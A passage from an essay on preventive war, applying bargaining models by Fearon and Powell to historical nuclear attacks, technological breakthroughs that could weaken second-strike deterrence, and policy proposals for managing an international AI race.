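Either way, attacking is worthwhile only if both p2 and c are below 2·p1 − 1. With p1 = 0.7 the limit is 0.4, so the attacker's chance of winning must be about to fall from 0.7 to below 0.4, and the cost of war must also be below 0.4.

| p1 | p2 | c | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can bring | Does attack pay? |
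|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | No, the decline is too small |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No, war costs too much |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No, the odds today are too poor |

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Two periods are a short future, and they make attack look harder to justify than it is. If the dispute goes on indefinitely, one generous concession today counts for little against decades of bad terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out this longer version. When governments care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks if

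fall in its chance of winning > d ÷ (1 − d)

where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 10 percent, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 percent, the fall must exceed 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

The formula assumes that the whole fall comes in one step. When power shifts a little each year, the rising state can usually make up for each year's shift with concessions that year. Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

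An energy breakthrough looks harmless by this standard. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined output. If the two economies started out equal, halving the cost of all energy in one would make it about 4 percent larger and lower its rival's chance of winning from 50 percent to 49. The rival would benefit from attacking only if war destroyed less than about 1 percent of what was at stake, even if the whole increase in output came overnight instead of over twenty years.

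The rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the temptation to attack. A state with a new superconductor could license it to its rival, something it couldn't do with a growing population. Most governments would probably give up part of their lead for safety only if they took the danger seriously.

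### What a rival cannot see

A state usually becomes stronger by choice, for example by building a reactor or paying for a laboratory. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if a rival could see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state would gain nothing by investing, so there would be neither a programme nor a war. They conclude that preventive war requires uncertainty. It happens when one state invests in the hope that nobody notices, or when the other attacks on a mistaken suspicion. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

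The numbers in the table's top row can show how sure an attacker has to be that its rival's secret programme exists. If the programme is real, waiting brings the declining state at most 1.1. If there is no programme, its chance of winning stays at 0.7 and waiting can bring 1.5. Attacking brings 1.2 in both cases, so it is the better choice once the declining state thinks the programme is more than 75 percent likely to exist. If the programme would leave it with no chance of winning, the threshold falls to 60 percent, so a government might act on weaker evidence when the technology is more frightening.

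### The record of preventive attacks

In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and this made them readier to risk a general war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, so Fearon treats the fear as one cause among several. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, therefore oversimplified when he wrote that "every war between the Great Powers" from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

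Since 1945, governments have discussed preventive attack mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. In early 1946 General Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Calls for preventive attack increased after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace", and the White House disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war that spring. The United States was more likely to win, but losing western Europe would have been a severe loss.

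China's programme prompted a more practical discussion. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance in Asia enough to justify the risks of attacking. That September President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb a month later. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if Moscow hit China's nuclear plants, but Moscow did not attack.

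On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid removed one route to a bomb, but it may have made Iraq more determined. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that after the raid a drifting programme became a serious secret one. By the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was working on several ways of enriching uranium, and its defeat in that war ended the effort.

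On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists, and nine days later American bombers struck three of the sites. Attacking had become less risky for Israel because it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah the year before. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by up to two years, but international inspectors could no longer verify where Iran kept more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, citing the nuclear programme among their reasons, and began the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz. An attack that delays a rival's programme may have to be repeated, and in this case the second attack did far more harm to the rest of the world.

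Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and both were already bitter enemies of the state that attacked them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear programme of a country they had recently fought.

No state seems to have openly attacked another in peacetime to stop a purely civilian technology. Israel bombed Osirak, officially a civilian reactor, because of its possible military use. The nearest case involving energy is the 1991 war over Kuwait, which Fearon reads as an attempt to keep Iraq from dominating the oil market, but Iraq had invaded first and the issue was control of oilfields. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, months after an American embargo cut off most of its oil. Cheap synthetic fuel would have weakened Japan's motive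 for attacking, so an energy breakthrough that reached importers could make some wars less likely.

Governments have usually responded to a rival's lead in civilian technology with subsidies, spying or export controls, as the United States and China have done with chips and magnets. Secret sabotage is harder to rule out than an open attack. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, though attacks small enough to hide also tend to achieve less.

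### Why a poor nuclear state can be safe from a rich one

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argued in the same volume that nuclear weapons greatly limit what a stronger state can take from a weaker one. He agrees with the strategist Thomas Schelling that nuclear weapons are new mainly because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state that could still do this after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability.

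His example is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now the Kim family's rule is quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not given Washington any obvious power to control North Korea's behavior.

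Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. There, the side that cares more can beat the side that is stronger. So even enormous economic growth would not let a state safely invade a nuclear rival. Under Powell's formula, no shift in power could make a preventive attack worthwhile, because a nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over.

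Nuclear weapons offer only limited protection. Fearon accepts that better weapons could help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival does not regard as vital. A nuclear arsenal also does little against economic pressure, as the United States found when China restricted magnet exports. A richer state could therefore gain a good deal from a nuclear rival without threatening its survival.

A technology could remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide only by letting its owner destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons in a first strike, or by stopping whatever survived. Destroying all of them is much harder than destroying most of them. If a rival has 100 mobile missile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions,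 so a leader would have no reliable estimate of the odds. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If one sensor revealed every launcher, they would tend to survive or be destroyed together, and a single breakthrough would matter much more.

### Three breakthroughs that could threaten a second strike

**Finding submarines.** Aircraft can pick up a submarine's magnetic disturbance only if they pass within about a kilometre of it. The signal weakens with the cube of distance:

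detection range ∝ (sensitivity)^(1/3)

A sensor that can pick up a signal a thousand times weaker has only ten times the range, but that would still make searches much faster. An aircraft that flies at 400 kilometres an hour and can detect targets up to one kilometre to each side needs about 6,250 hours to search 5 million square kilometres of ocean. With ten times the range, it would need 625 hours, so 26 aircraft could cover the area in about a day.

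A better superconductor would not provide all of that by itself. Laboratory superconducting sensors are already extremely sensitive, and the harder problem at sea is noise from waves, the aircraft and natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field. Software has to separate a submarine's signal from that noise, and Pruet and colleagues describe a long-running effort to improve this with AI. A superconductor that needed less cooling would mainly let a navy put the sensors on large numbers of drones.

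Pruet and colleagues consider a scenario in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster. When the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what they would otherwise have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. But the scenario speeds up only the search for submarines. If AI also sped up research into hiding them, the searchers would gain less, and if the cube law held, a century of better sensors might extend detection range less than one would expect.

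Navies have several ways to protect submarines from detection. They already run current through coils in the hull to cancel part of its magnetism, and the Soviet Union built some attack submarines from titanium, which is hardly magnetic. Drones could tow magnets as decoys. Russia keeps many of its missile submarines in waters near home, where hostile patrol aircraft would have trouble surviving. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

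**Stealth coatings.** The distance at which a radar can see an aircraft depends on the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects:

detection range ∝ (reflection)^(1/4)

A coating that cut a bomber's radar reflection by 99 percent would reduce the distance at which radar could detect it from, for example, 400 kilometres to about 126. At 900 kilometres an hour, the warning time would fall from 27 minutes to 8. Leaders with so little time might hand launch decisions to local commanders or to machines, which would make an accidental war more likely.

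Defenders could respond with longer-wavelength radars, which such coatings absorb less well, or with satellites that detect heat. The coating would also make bombers and cruise missiles that survived an attack harder to shoot down, so it might strengthen second strikes once both sides had it.

Lighter materials could make missile interceptors faster, and better energy storage could make laser weapons more practical. A defence that works against a full attack is very hard to build, since one that stopped 90 percent of 300 warheads would still let 30 through. The same defence looks more threatening when combined with a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of the 300 warheads on the ground, 15 would be left, and the defence would let only one or two through.

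Fearon replies that a state facing such a defence could still deliver its bombs by using missiles that change course unpredictably, adding cheap decoys, or smuggling small weapons into the enemy's country. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly, it seems, because of American missile defence. These countermeasures would probably work, but several would be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city is harder to control than a submarine, and its discovery would start a crisis.

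Speed matters here, as it does in Powell's model. A navy could adapt to sensors that improved over thirty years. If the same improvement took three years, the navy might be exposed for a decade, and its government would know throughout that its position was getting worse.

### Is the danger in the technology or in what leaders believe?

Three contributors to the RAND volume disagree about how such fears would work. They discuss artificial general intelligence, but the argument also applies to other technologies.

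Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger. In Kreps's account, states that cannot judge a rival's capabilities assume the worst, arm themselves and frighten the rival in turn, as in the repeated Soviet-American crises between 1945 and 1962. She therefore prefers fast progress that others can observe to a long period of uncertainty. She hopes advanced AI would help governments predict how a rival will interpret their actions.

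Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed of change in AI is itself dangerous. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up hotlines, while relative positions in AI can change in weeks. Brundage warns that a state which thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

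Mueller, who thinks leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than what it can do, is less worried about an attack. An attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence, and leaders seldom knowingly take very large risks when they go to war. China might not want to stop an American lead in AI, since it could let the Americans pay for the research and then copy it. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what its technology will do, though companies looking for investors have an incentive to oversell it.

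Kreps's remedy, more openness, can prevent only wars that come from ignorance, and only if the facts are less alarming than what states feared. Powell uses Britain in the 1930s to show that learning more can also bring war closer. The British government made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it fought once it became confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

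For most new materials, laboratories can check a public claim, as they did with LK-99, and the small size of the economic gain would soon become clear. A submarine detector is harder to verify, because a navy will hide one if it has it and cannot prove that it doesn't. Fearon found similar secrecy before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan knew that its forces were better than Russia supposed, but it couldn't show this without revealing how it planned to win, and Russia refused to compromise.

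Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side suspects the other is about to strike.

### Sabotage, restraint and riding it out

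In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, secretly at first and with physical attacks on data centres if necessary. No state would try because each would expect this response.

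This is close to Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, in which a believable threat stops a visible programme. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable or the programme visible enough. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace when neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

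MAIM would do even less about a breakthrough in energy or materials. Bombing a data centre cannot erase a rival's knowledge of a compound it has already found, and the factories that make the product would be ordinary industrial plants spread over many sites. The bombing might also create the fear it was meant to remove, since a state that lost its data centres could wonder whether its submarines would be attacked next.

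Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both improve their intelligence and make their societies harder to damage. The promise is the weak point, and Patell and Guest (2026) identify two difficulties with it in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A penalty for breaking the promise that seems heavy today may seem trivial to a state that has become far stronger, and a later government may want different things. The second difficulty arose with the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences, from which the United States withdrew thirty years later. Patell and Guest still think restraint could help when rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, since a little reassurance might then be enough.

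*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, proposes that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Unlike a promise, this protection does not depend on the rival's intentions.

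Mueller's earlier chapter contains the main objections. A state pays for most defences in advance, even if no attack comes, and an enemy can look for the points left unprotected. Companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Some countermeasures also look like preparations for attack, and a state that makes itself invulnerable cannot reassure its rival that it remains open to retaliation.

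A state that chose not to attack over a rival's new sensors and coatings would need to start work on countermeasures before anyone had the breakthrough. A submarine takes well over a decade to design and build, so a navy that waited for proof would be too late, though decoys take much less time. A navy could also test each new sensor on its own submarines to learn how serious the threat was.
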